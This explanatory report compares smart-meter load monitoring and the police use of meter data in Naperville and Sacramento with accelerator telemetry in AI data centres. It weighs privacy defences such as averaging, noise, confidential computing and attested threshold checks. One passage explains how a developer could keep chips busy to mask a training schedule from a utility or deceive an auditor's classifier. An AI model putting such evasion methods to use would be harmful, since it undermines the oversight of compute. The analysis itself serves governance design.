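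## What smart electricity meters taught about load data

Electricity companies collected revealing usage records long before cloud providers did. An old household meter gave the company one total a month. A smart meter records consumption at short intervals, often every 15 minutes, and sends the readings in automatically. The company uses them for purposes such as locating power cuts and charging less at quiet times. But the readings also contain a good deal of information about life in the home, and police in one US city used that information for years.

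### Identifying appliances from outside the house

George Hart worked out the basic method of non-intrusive load monitoring at MIT in the early 1980s, with funding from the Electric Power Research Institute, the US electricity industry's research body. Utilities wanted to know how much electricity each kind of appliance used, but they had to send someone into the home to wire up a sensor for each one. Hart's *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Data Acquisition Method* (1984), an early progress report, described measuring only the total power entering the house and using software to work out how much each appliance used. Researchers call the method non-intrusive because nobody has to go inside.

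The software looks for sudden steps in the total. An appliance adds a characteristic amount of power when it switches on and removes the same amount when it switches off, a pattern called its load signature. Hart used both real and reactive power. Real power, measured in watts (W), does the useful work, while reactive power, measured in volt-amperes reactive (VAR), flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors. A refrigerator and a small heater may draw the same real power, but the refrigerator's motor also draws reactive power and the heater draws almost none.

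Hart's overview, *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring*, gives the example of a refrigerator that draws 250 W and 200 VAR. An earlier article, Hart's *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (1989), has a hair dryer that draws 1,000 W and 25 VAR. In a house with both, a short stretch of the morning might look like this:

| Time | Total at the meter | Change | Inference |
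|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 100 W, 20 VAR | – | Background use |
| 7:01 | 350 W, 220 VAR | +250 W, +200 VAR | Refrigerator on |
| 7:05 | 1,350 W, 245 VAR | +1,000 W, +25 VAR | Hair dryer on |
| 7:10 | 1,100 W, 45 VAR | −250 W, −200 VAR | Refrigerator off |
| 7:12 | 100 W, 20 VAR | −1,000 W, −25 VAR | Hair dryer off |

The hair dryer ran for seven minutes and used about 0.12 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The utility wanted the energy figure, but the record also shows that somebody was up and probably getting ready to go out, because a hair dryer, unlike the refrigerator, needs a person to switch it on.

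Hart's software identified appliances without a list of what was in the house. It grouped steps of similar size, then used timing to work out what each group was. An electric stove's burner, for instance, holds a medium heat by switching fully on and off every few seconds, while an oven does so every few minutes. In tests in three homes, the prototype detected 75% to 90% of the times when the appliances it had identified switched on or off. It couldn't track very small loads, appliances that never switch off, or those whose power varies smoothly, such as a light on a dimmer.

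Even so, the prototype revealed residents' private habits. Hart inferred from the use of the water pump, water heater and bathroom light that one resident regularly showered at noon, which the residents confirmed. In another home, the record showed when someone made the bed, because the water bed's heater ran for shorter periods when the blankets were on. The monitor also found a broken septic pump that the owner didn't know about. The same kind of readings exposed both the fault and the showers, so a utility that collected them to find faults could also have used them to learn residents' habits.

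### From appliances to television programmes

Later researchers took readings much more often and studied what a single appliance was doing. In *Multimedia Content Identification Through Smart Meter Power Usage Profiles* (2012), Greveler, Glösekötter and colleagues tested whether readings sent every two seconds by a commercial smart meter in a German home could show what was on television.

The household's television dimmed its backlight in dark scenes, and a white picture took about 70 W more than a black one. Greveler and colleagues calculated the brightness of every frame of a film and predicted the set's power from it:

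*predicted power = brightness ÷ b, or 1 if brightness is above b*

Here 0 stands for the television's minimum power and 1 for its maximum, and *b* is the brightness at which it reaches that maximum. They averaged the prediction over two-second periods to match the meter, then compared five minutes of it (150 values) with the household's record. They counted a correlation above 0.85 as a match, where 1 means that the two series rise and fall in perfect proportion. With no major appliances running, the correlation was between 0.93 and 0.98 for the opening minutes of two films and a television episode.

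Identifying a film among many was harder. According to the paper's text, the software found 11 of 12 five-minute extracts in a collection of 653 video files, with one false match, but the paper's results table lists only eight, with no false matches, for the same settings. In a home with four residents using other appliances, the software also produced 35.5 false matches a day. Many were easy to dismiss because they involved loads too large for a television, such as 4,000 W, and none remained when the researchers required matches for two extracts from the same film. One of the six televisions tested gave no usable signal. News and talk shows, which have nearly constant brightness, were difficult or impossible to identify from recordings. Live broadcasts were easier to identify because the observer knows the time and has only a few dozen channels to choose from.

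In *Identification of TV Channel Watching from Smart Meter Data Using Energy Disaggregation*, Schirmer, Mporas and Sheikh-Akbari (2020) played 20 one-minute videos, standing in for 20 channels, on a computer monitor and took 50 electricity readings a second. To imitate a busy household, they added the recorded consumption of a real house with up to 26 appliances running. Their software subtracted the average from each stretch of the signal, which removed most of the effect of large steady loads. It then compared what remained with reference recordings from a different model of monitor. It picked the right video, or correctly found that none was playing, about 94% of the time, compared with about 5% for a random guess among the 21 options.

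This is a strong result for a narrow task. The software only had to choose from a short list, as in the tests of accelerator recognition. Schirmer and colleagues tuned its settings on half of the data they used for evaluation, and their prototype meter for individual circuits takes readings far more often than a utility needs for billing. The two television studies also don't isolate the effect of sampling rate, because they differ in the screens, the videos and the number of candidates.

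### What 15-minute readings show

Readings at 15-minute intervals don't show the detail of a television programme, because each one covers three of Greveler and colleagues' five-minute extracts. Most individual appliances also become hard to tell apart. A 2,000 W kettle that boils for three minutes uses 0.1 kWh, which raises the 15-minute average by 400 W, the same as a 400 W appliance that runs for the whole period. The refrigerator in the example might switch on and off within a single interval.

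| Time between readings | Readings a day | Readings during a three-minute kettle boil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | Less than one |
| 15 minutes | 96 | Less than one |
| 2 seconds | 43,200 | 90 |
| 0.02 seconds | 4.32 million | 9,000 |

Large or long activities remain visible. An electric car that charges at 7,000 W for four hours raises 16 readings in a row. The record also shows when the household gets up, goes to bed and is away, at least if its habits are fairly regular. Schirmer and colleagues cite earlier research that estimated working routines and the number of people in a home from meter data.

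Such habits can also identify a household after the company has removed its name. Suppose an observer knows four nights when a family was away, and one home in 50 is empty on any given night. Among 650,000 households, the expected number that match all four nights by chance is about 0.1 (650,000 × 0.02⁴). This is optimistic because it assumes that the nights are independent and that the observer can always recognise an empty house, but a few more known dates would make up for many mistakes.

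### Naperville: a search, but a reasonable one

Naperville, Illinois, owns its electricity utility. It used an $11 million federal grant to replace residents' meters with smart meters that took a reading every 15 minutes, and it kept the data for up to three years. Residents could not refuse the replacement, though they could ask for a meter without a radio. That meter recorded the same data, and someone had to collect it in person.

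A group of residents sued under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Two civil-liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Privacy International, supported them and argued in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Privacy International* (2017) that readings taken at known times reveal far more about private life than a monthly total does.

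In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that collecting 15-minute electricity readings from homes was a search. It relied on a 2001 Supreme Court case in which police had pointed a thermal camera at a house and concluded from the heat that someone was growing cannabis under lamps. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search even though the camera showed only warm patches on a roof and wall, and the Seventh Circuit considered the meter readings at least as informative. It also rejected the city's argument that residents gave up their privacy by choosing to buy electricity, since people have no real choice about having power at home.

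The court nevertheless found the search reasonable. The utility's own staff collected the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and the city had promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The court weighed this limited intrusion against the benefits of faster repairs, cheaper power and a more stable grid. It warned that its conclusion could change if a city took readings more often or gave the police or other officials easier access to the data.

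The ruling is limited evidence of what the data reveals. The lower court had ended the case before trial, so the appeals court had to accept as true the residents' claims that the readings revealed their sleep, meals and appliance use. Nobody had tested in court how much of that Naperville's readings disclosed.

### Sacramento: 33,000 tips

Naperville kept its utility's data from the police, but the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) in California worked with them. According to EFF, which represented the residents who sued, SMUD searched the records of all its 650,000 customers several times a year at the request of police looking for homes where people grew cannabis. It picked out customers with high monthly use and checked their hourly readings for suspicious patterns. Over more than a decade, it gave the police more than 33,000 tips.

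*Sacramento Uses Smart Electric Meters To Spy on Residents* (Tuccille, 2025) reports that the threshold for suspicious electricity use fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. Californians may legally grow a few cannabis plants at home, so even correctly identifying grow lamps from meter data would not establish an offence.

One of the people who sued, Alfonso Nguyen, has a spinal injury and charges an electric wheelchair at home. In an account published by EFF, Nguyen describes two visits from sheriff's deputies. On the second visit, the deputies said SMUD had told them the house used too much electricity, accused Nguyen of growing cannabis and threatened an arrest. Nguyen says nobody has ever grown it there. Charging a wheelchair every night takes perhaps 60 kWh a month, so it probably doesn't explain all of the consumption, but several ordinary uses can together push a household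 over a threshold.

Searching everyone makes such mistakes likely. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of 650,000 households produces 6,500 false suspects. Prejudice can add to the errors. EFF alleges that more than 85% of the city's fines for growing cannabis at home went to owners of Asian descent, and that a police official removed the non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists before passing it on.

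SMUD (2025) defended the arrangement in a court filing, arguing that the usage data belonged to the utility, that the law required it to answer police requests, and that customers had consented to some sharing and could opt out of smart meters.

Sacramento County Superior Court ruled against SMUD in November 2025 and entered its final judgment in January 2026. Its *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that SMUD had broken a state law on the confidentiality of customer data. That law has an exception for ongoing investigations, and SMUD had given the police a request form with the words "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. The court held that regular requests for whole postal areas, with no report of a crime, were not an investigation.

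EFF fairly describes the result as the end of a "dragnet", but the judgment is narrow. The court ordered SMUD to stop handing over data by postal area when there is no ongoing investigation. SMUD may still answer a request about a particular home that the police are investigating. The court granted no relief against the city or its police and rejected the claim that the scheme was an unreasonable search under the California constitution. Neither of the two claims it decided was about discrimination. The residents won because California had a specific law on electricity records.

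Hart had foreseen much of this in 1989. Police ordinarily learn of an offence and then look for the offender. Hart warned that a search of everyone's records turns up the offence and a suspect at the same time, and leaves suspects to prove that they did nothing wrong. Almost none of the scientists and engineers Hart talked to about the monitor saw any danger in it.

### What the remedies hid, and what they cost

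**Longer intervals** between readings are the simplest protection. They hide the use of most small appliances, but utilities lose some of the benefits they bought smart meters for. A company with one reading a month can't charge less for electricity at night, and it needs regular readings to locate a power cut quickly. Longer intervals also wouldn't have protected everyone in Sacramento, because part of the screening there used monthly totals, which an old mechanical meter would also have provided. Timed readings do disclose more, as EFF and Privacy International said, but a monthly total was enough to bring a household under suspicion.

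**Consent** has worked poorly. The Seventh Circuit pointed out that Naperville could have avoided the dispute by giving residents a genuine choice, as many other utilities had. But Hart argued that a typical customer wouldn't understand how much the readings contain and so couldn't give informed consent. The company that metered the German home, for example, showed customers a smoothed version of their consumption on its website but held every two-second reading. The company also claimed in its contract that it encrypted the data, but Greveler and colleagues found that it did not. Relying on consent can also bias research, because the people who volunteer for monitoring may be unusually careful with energy.

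**Aggregation** means releasing only the combined consumption of many homes. Some US regulators have used a "15/15 rule", under which a published total must cover at least 15 customers and no single customer may account for more than 15% of it. Aggregation protects customers' privacy from those who receive the totals, but not from the utility, which still holds the individual readings.

Cryptographers have proposed ways to keep the readings from the utility too. In one scheme that Greveler and colleagues describe, the meters add secret numbers to their readings, and those numbers sum to zero across the group. Suppose three homes are using 300, 500 and 1,200 W, and their secret numbers are 700, −200 and −500. The utility receives 1,000, 300 and 700, which are useless individually but add up to the correct total of 2,000 W. But this only works if every meter reports. If the third one fails,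 its −500 is missing, and the sum of the other two is 500 W too high. The utility also can't bill individual homes from these numbers.

**Batteries** change the electricity a home draws from the grid, not the meter's record of it. Hart suggested that a household could charge and discharge a storage device at random, creating false steps in the load that would make the monitor almost useless. Hiding a kettle takes only 0.1 kWh of storage, but hiding the daily routine takes much more. A home that averages 1 kW and uses 3 kW for four hours in the evening needs 8 kWh to make its load look constant. A battery can't hide the monthly total, and slightly increases it because charging and discharging waste some energy. In Sacramento this would have moved a household closer to the threshold. Hart also noted that the masking is detectable, and that the first people to buy such equipment would probably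 be hiding a crime.

**Private billing** lets the company check a bill without seeing the readings behind it. One version uses Pedersen commitments, which work like sealed envelopes that can be added together. For each reading *x*, the meter picks a random number *r* and sends the company

*c = g^x × h^r*

where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime. The company can't work out *x* from *c*. To check a bill, it raises each commitment to the price for that period and multiplies the results. This gives a commitment to the whole bill, which the household opens by disclosing the bill and one combined random number.

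If a household uses 3 kWh at 40 cents and 5 kWh at 10 cents, the company learns only that the bill is 170 cents, which is also the bill for 4 kWh at the high price and 1 kWh at the low one. But if the company could also ask for the same period's bill at 20 cents throughout, the answer of 160 cents would let it work out both readings. Someone therefore has to limit how many times the company can ask for a period's bill at different prices. The meter must also sign its readings so that the household can't invent them, and the German meter didn't sign them. A utility that relies on private bills alone also loses the readings it uses to run the network.

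### How far the comparison with accelerators goes

| | Household smart meter | Accelerator telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | One total for all appliances | Separate readings for each chip |
| Usual sampling rate | One reading every 15 to 60 minutes | One reading a second |
| Customers | 650,000 at one utility | A few very large tenants and many small ones |
| First purpose | Billing, running the grid | Billing, maintenance |
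| Possible reuse | Policing, advertising | Competing with tenants, enforcing rules |
| Result of a false match | A police visit | An inquiry, or pressure to disclose more |
| Interest at risk | Privacy at home | Trade secrets and business plans |

A cloud provider has a better signal than Hart, who had to separate a refrigerator from a hair dryer in a single total. The provider has the equivalent of a meter on every appliance. The utility that supplies a data centre has a worse signal than either. *Multiresolution Transient Event Detector for Nonintrusive Load Monitoring* explains that steps in power are less informative in commercial and industrial buildings, where operators work to even out the behaviour of different loads. *Non Intrusive Electrical Load Monitoring in Commercial Buildings* reports that it is difficult to divide a building's 15- to 60-minute readings among its main equipment.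 Large synchronised training runs are an exception because their rhythm can show up on the grid itself.

For both electricity meters and accelerator telemetry, the useful comparison is between the reading interval and the length of the event that the owner wants to hide. Comparing sampling rates alone is misleading. One reading a second is 900 times as frequent as one every 15 minutes, and twice as frequent as the readings that identified films. But a 15-minute reading covers about five kettle boils, while a one-second reading covers hundreds of a neural network's operations. Ordinary telemetry is therefore coarser for studying a model's inner structure than Naperville's meters were for detecting kettles, but it is extremely detailed for following the schedule of a two-month training run.

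SMUD's 650,000 customers were no safer for being so many, because a computer could search them all. Large numbers do help protect customers when a company publishes only totals, but AI developers are badly placed to benefit. Anthropic's share of Amazon's AI business is probably far too large for a combined total to pass the 15/15 rule. SMUD may soon have the same difficulty with data centres. CBS News' *SMUD discusses policies for large data centers* reports that in November 2026 the utility was studying two possible projects, which is too few to meet the rule's minimum of 15 customers.

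The experience with meters applies best to the reuse of data for another purpose. SMUD needed no new equipment to help the police, only a request and an analyst. A cloud provider that wanted to study its tenants, or a regulator that wanted to use safety records to enforce export controls, would need just as little. The pre-printed form also shows that a rule allowing access for a stated purpose restrains nobody if the requester only has to assert the purpose and the data holder has no reason to check. Naperville's requirement of a warrant or court order was stronger because a judge had to approve the request.

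Software that detects training can mistake a busy service for a training run, much as SMUD's analysts could mistake a household's ordinary consumption for lamps. An AI developer wrongly suspected of an unreported run would not face a home search by deputies, as a household might, and it has lawyers and detailed logs. But the logs that would clear it might also contain secrets it wants to protect. It would then have to choose between staying under suspicion and disclosing how it uses its chips. Hart's objection about the burden of proof applies to companies too.

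The legal reasoning transfers least well. The Seventh Circuit's decision depended on the special protection that US law gives the home and on the city's ownership of the utility. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict what a private cloud provider does with its own records. The law that decided the Sacramento case covers electricity customers, and cloud tenants have no close equivalent. But a large developer can negotiate its contract and spread its work over several providers, while a household can't realistically do without electricity. Trade secrets also lose value with time, since the date of a training run matters little once the model is on sale, while a person's illness may stay private for life.

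The protections developed for smart meter data mostly assume that the utility is a fairly neutral holder and that the danger comes from whoever asks for the data. A cloud provider that sells its own AI models, however, has a motive that SMUD never had, because it could use accelerator telemetry to compete with its customers. It may therefore have more to gain from the data than any outside party that asks for it.

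## Making usage records reveal less

Engineers can make usage records less revealing by restricting who reads them, storing less detail, adding random errors, keeping the chip's activity steady, or releasing only a conclusion drawn from the readings. A measure that works against one observer often doesn't work against another. Each measure also removes information that somebody uses, so operators make repairs more slowly or auditors have weaker evidence.

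### Restricted access

When NVIDIA limited its profiling counters to administrators after *Rendered Insecure*, ordinary developers could no longer profile even their own programs. But from driver version R610, an administrator can let a user profile their own programs without also letting them profile the whole GPU. This permission applies to every GPU the user can already reach, and an older setting that opens the counters to everyone overrides it. Neither the original limit nor the new permission restricts the provider.

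Ordinary users could still read power and temperature, the two signals *Energon* uses. NVIDIA's advice to switch telemetry off covered only partitioned GPUs and confidential computing, and Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the company was still evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. The researchers propose reserving both sensors for administrators and leaving ordinary users with utilisation and memory use. That would stop their own attack, but a neighbour might still recognise some models, because four of the seven sensors in the MIT benchmark measured utilisation or memory.

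They also suggest that a developer build several versions of a model with similar abilities and pick one at random for each request. This could confuse even the provider's classifier, at least until the provider had measured every version. The developer would have to build, test and store all of them, and the chip-hours on the bill would still show how much the service was used.

### What confidential computing still exposes

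Confidential computing is meant to protect a tenant from the provider itself. The tenant's program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys the provider never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists the model's weights, prompts, intermediate results and generated text among the data this protects.

The mode also reduces telemetry. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the mode switches off the performance counters. The server's remote-management controller normally gives technicians temperatures and performance counters, but the mode restricts it to anonymous information about the card's health. Power and temperature are ordinary signs of health, so a provider may still receive them.

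In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tried to read every location in the 16 MB address range that administrators normally use to control an H100. The share of locations that returned a value other than zero or an error fell from 7.94% with confidential computing mode off to 0.02% with it on. That still left 1,042 readable locations, and NVIDIA hasn't published what most of its control registers do.

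Gu and colleagues also found that the mode encrypts the commands passing between the driver and the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable, so the provider can follow the status of each command. Timing also gave a clue to the size of transfers on this channel, because transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. They recommend encrypting the metadata and making all transfers take the same time. These leaks look minor, since the transfers carry management data and the tests did not identify a model from them.

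Confidential computing protects weights and data much better than it protects a training schedule, because its larger gap is outside the chip. The provider can still reconstruct a job's layout from network flow records, as LLMPrism did, and it also has its scheduler logs, its bills and any power meters in the building.

The mode reduces speed only modestly. NVIDIA's tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on a server with its Blackwell Ultra chips included slowdowns of 3.6% to 4.1%. The effect on debugging is greater, as the mode blocks developer tools such as Nsight Systems, NVIDIA warns. A separate development mode keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on.

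Confidential computing also creates a new record, because a tenant normally runs an attestation before sending any data. This check confirms that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware. NVIDIA states in its terms that its attestation service collects device data and telemetry, and may collect the customer's IP address. A tenant that hides its work from the provider may therefore reveal to NVIDIA when it starts using a confidential GPU.

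### Intel's energy readings after PLATYPUS

Intel faced a similar problem with its processors, which count the energy they use and update the figure about once a millisecond. An attacker might use this counter to recover an encryption key. Linux let any logged-in user read the counter until November 2020, when researchers published an attack called PLATYPUS. Ubuntu's *CVE-2020-8694* (2020) credits the discovery to Moritz Lipp, Michael Schwarz and five others.

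Linux developers restricted the counter to administrators. That was not enough for Intel's secure enclaves, which are supposed to keep secrets even from an administrator, so Intel also changed the readings. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* describes three versions of this change:

- The 2020 version replaced the measurement with an estimate based on the processor's activity. Over one second, the estimate could differ from the unfiltered reading by up to 50%.
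- The 2021 version added random noise to the real measurement and changed how often the reported value was updated. The typical difference was below 2% over one second, but 5% to 15% over a tenth of a second.
- The 2024 version made the noise grow with the processor's power on server chips, and protected another register that contained the same energy data.

In Intel's example, a program uses 169 joules with one input and 171 with another. With noise added to the readings, either input might produce a reading from 165 to 185 joules, so a single reading no longer distinguishes them. Monitoring software now needs administrator rights. Ubuntu's *Platypus* (2020) warned that the first update stopped some computers from booting.

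The same amount of noise would do little to protect an AI developer. Intel needed to hide a difference of about 1%, whereas an H100's power can fall by 80% in every training step. An error of 15% would leave that fall visible. The noise also mostly averages out over an hour or a day, which helps anyone measuring energy use or following a training run.

### Coarser readings

Averaging hides fast changes much more effectively. Suppose that a chip's power rises and falls in a smooth wave with frequency *f*, and that the record holds only its average over each window of length *W*. The size of the wave in the record, as a fraction of its true size, is

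*|sin(π × f × W)| ÷ (π × f × W)*

with the angle in radians. The sine is never larger than 1, so the fraction is at most 1 ÷ (π × *f* × *W*). Complete cycles cancel out because the power is above its mean for as long as it is below. Only the incomplete cycle left over in each window has any effect, and a longer window spreads that effect over more time.

A five-second training step has a frequency of 0.2 Hz. Averaging over one-minute windows leaves at most 1 ÷ (π × 0.2 × 60), or about 2.7%, of the wave's amplitude. If the chip's power swings between 140 and 700 watts, or 280 watts either side of the midpoint, the one-minute averages vary by no more than 7.4 watts either side. With 15-minute windows, they vary by no more than about half a watt either side.

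| Averaging window | Share of a five-second cycle that remains | Readings in a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 94% | 5.2 million |
| 1 minute | At most 2.7% | 86,400 |
| 15 minutes | At most 0.18% | 5,760 |
| 1 day | At most 0.002% | 60 |

Real power traces have sharper edges than a smooth wave, but they can be written as sums of smooth waves at the same frequency and its multiples. The limit is even lower for the higher-frequency waves. An observer with records from thousands of synchronised chips could recover a little more, because adding the records cancels much of the random measurement error.

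The record has to contain true averages. One instantaneous reading a minute also produces 86,400 readings in 60 days, but each can fall anywhere in the full 560-watt range. If a training step lasts 5.1 seconds, those readings rise and fall about once every four minutes. An observer who already knew that a step took roughly five seconds could work out its exact length from this slower pattern.

Averaging power readings hides very little about when a run starts and ends or how much energy it uses. Multiplying each average by the length of its window and adding the results gives the exact energy used. The start time can be estimated more precisely than the length of the window. If a chip draws 100 watts when idle and averages 420 watts during training, a first 15-minute reading of 260 watts suggests that training began halfway through. A three-minute interruption would lower a reading by 64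 watts, so restarts also remain visible.

Less detailed records slow the operator's diagnosis of problems. Alibaba's system relies on one-second network readings to group chips by their bursts of activity, which a 15-minute average would erase. A provider could keep detailed readings for a week and then replace them with averages. This would limit what a thief, a court or a curious manager could obtain later, but not what the provider could infer during that week.

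### Added noise and differential privacy

Random noise can come with a mathematical guarantee. Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced the standard one, differential privacy, in 2006. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of records that are identical except that one includes a certain customer and the other doesn't. A method *M* for producing reports satisfies the guarantee if, for any two such sets and any group *S* of possible reports,

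*P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)*

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, any given report is at most 2.72 times as likely with the customer in the data as without. An observer who began with even odds that the customer was in the data could end up at most 73% sure of it.

For a published total, the usual method is the Laplace mechanism:

*published total = true total + random noise of scale b, where b = Δ ÷ ε*

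Here Δ is the most that adding or removing one customer can change the true total. The noise comes from a distribution in which the probability density of an error *x* is proportional to *e^(−|x| ÷ b)*, so adding or removing a customer changes the density at any published value by a factor of at most *e^(Δ ÷ b)*, which equals *e^ε*. The average size of the error is *b*.

Suppose a provider wants to publish the chip-hours used in one region during a 30-day month, and its largest customer could run 16,384 chips continuously. That customer could add up to 11.8 million chip-hours to the total, so at ε = 1 the average error is also 11.8 million. If the true total is 20 million, the published figure will be wrong by 59% on average, which makes it nearly useless.

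In a region with 5,000 customers, each with one eight-chip server running all month, the same calculation gives a total of 28.8 million chip-hours and an average error of 5,760, or 0.02%. Noise therefore works well for small customers and badly for the large AI developers whose usage is the most sensitive. The provider could instead hide only what a large customer did on any one day. The average error in the 20 million total would then fall to about 2%, but the guarantee for the whole month would weaken to ε = 30, which is practically no protection.

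Each new report weakens the protection, because independent noise averages out and the values of ε add up. Twelve monthly reports at ε = 1 guarantee only ε = 12 for the year, at which an observer who started with even odds could become more than 99.999% sure. To keep the year's total at ε = 1, the provider would have to add twelve times as much noise each month, making the average error 142 million chip-hours on a monthly total of 20 million. A single annual report with the same protection would have an average error of 59%, the same as a single monthly report at ε = 1. Publishing less often therefore reduces accuracy much less than adding more noise does.

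Adding noise to usage records makes them unsuitable for billing, because customers won't pay for chip-hours they never used. It also makes them unsuitable for auditing a single developer, because the noise is meant to hide how much any one customer contributed.

Some devices add noise to their power draw instead of to the reading. Mohammadi and colleagues describe circuits that draw unpredictable amounts of extra power. This also adds noise to measurements from an outsider's probe, but it wastes energy. Their survey covers other hardware defences, such as performing operations in a random order or combining each secret value with a random number. These defences mostly protect weights and individual layers, which ordinary usage records barely reveal, and would do little to hide when a run began.

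### Steadier power

The power smoothing that protects the electricity grid also hides activity from anyone who sees only power readings. If a 700-watt chip may not fall below 90% of its rated power, its power can swing by at most 70 watts instead of 560. A five-second cycle would then move one-minute averages by less than a watt either side of the mean.

The benefit depends on where the observer measures. Rack batteries don't change the GPU's readings, and even extra calculations leave the regular pattern of gradient exchanges visible in the NVLink and network counters. Firmware that steadies the power may also need information about the real workload to set how much extra power to draw. Similarly, Intel's processors use the exact energy figures for power control and add noise only to the figures that software can read.

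To hide the end of a run, a developer would have to keep the chips busy after the work was finished, since smoothing alone would not be enough. Keeping 16,384 chips at 630 watts each instead of an idle 100 would use an extra 208 megawatt-hours a day, which would cost about $17,000 at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. Renting the chips for the day at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $786,000, so a developer that had already paid for them could hide its schedule from the electricity company quite cheaply.

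A developer could use the same trick to deceive an auditor. But it would need to disguise more than power, because a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's also uses memory, utilisation and PCIe readings.

### Local analysis

The chip or server can also analyse its own readings and release only the result, such as whether a training run has passed 10^26 operations. O'Gara and colleagues suggest doing this in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter. They also propose that chips enforce some rules themselves, which would reduce the need to send data to a regulator.

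Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something, and repeated answers reveal much more. A run on 16,384 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, reaches 10^25 operations on its eighteenth day. An auditor who asked every day whether the run had passed that figure would learn when it did. With the start date and a reasonable guess at the speed of each chip, the auditor could then estimate the number of chips. An auditor who could change the threshold could use ten well-chosen questions to narrow a total to about a thousandth of its possible range. The threshold and the dates of the checks therefore need to be fixed in advance, much as private electricity billing needs a limit on questions about prices.

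Licences raise the same problem. Under one proposal that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, a chip works only while it has a valid licence for a certain amount of use. At 400 trillion operations a second, a licence for 10^21 operations lasts about 29 days, and one for 10^18 lasts 42 minutes. With the smaller licence, renewal requests would form a usage trace with a reading every 42 minutes. Smaller licences therefore give a regulator faster control over a chip but reveal more about the customer's use of it.

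A single chip counts only its own operations, so its count can't show whether a large run has passed a threshold. Some trusted component has to add up the counts from thousands of chips. It could do this without seeing each count if the chips masked their counts with secret numbers that cancel out in the total, a method cryptographers proposed for electricity meters. But a missing chip would make the total wrong, and chips in large runs fail often.

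It is also unclear how much access the analysis needs. O'Gara and colleagues say that performance counters might be enough to classify a job, but that the monitor might have to inspect the program's memory. The more it can read, the more a fault or a break-in could expose. Detecting training takes only simple readings, but checking which data or methods a developer used would probably take more access.

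The developer must trust that the analysis releases only the agreed answer, and the auditor must trust that the counts are real and the program is unaltered. Attestation can help with both. According to Gu and colleagues, each NVIDIA GPU contains a unique secret from the factory and uses a key derived from it to sign a report on its firmware and settings. The verifier compares 64 entries in the report with reference values from NVIDIA. Developer and auditor therefore both rely on NVIDIA, which makes the chip, signs its firmware and supplies the reference values. Much of the design remains closed to outside inspection.

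Publishing the monitoring program would let developers check what it releases. O'Gara and colleagues support this but note that chip designers may worry about exposing their own secrets. They also point out that most chip security is designed to protect the user, who in this case may be the attacker. NVIDIA doesn't claim that its confidential mode resists sophisticated physical attacks, which matters when a developer owns the building and can open the machines. Sealed enclosures that erase a chip's keys when they detect tampering would help, but in a cluster of thousands of chips, even a low rate of false alarms could interrupt training.

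### How much detail each purpose needs

A provider that collects and uses the same detailed record for every purpose exposes its customers more than any single purpose requires. A bill needs only the chip-hours of each machine type, with separate totals if the price changes during the month. Fault diagnosis needs readings every second, but only for the affected job and only until the repair is finished.

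An investigator who suspects an unreported training run needs more detail than a bill provides. Fifteen-minute averages would show when the chips were busy and how much energy they used, but not whether they were training a model. A few short samples of one-second readings could help determine that, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needed only a few seconds of data. Someone would have to save those samples before any suspicion arose, ideally encrypted, with a court or other independent body controlling the key.

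| Purpose | Least detailed record that serves it | What the record still discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Chip-hours by machine type and price, once per billing period | The customer's spending and approximate scale |
| Fault diagnosis | One-second readings for the affected job, deleted after the repair | The length of a training step, the job's layout and its interruptions during that time |
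| Threshold checks | One signed yes-or-no answer per agreed date, at a fixed threshold | Which side of the threshold the total is on, and roughly when it crossed |
| Investigation | Fifteen-minute averages for the chips and dates in question, plus a few short one-second samples | The start, end and approximate size of the run, and whether it was training |
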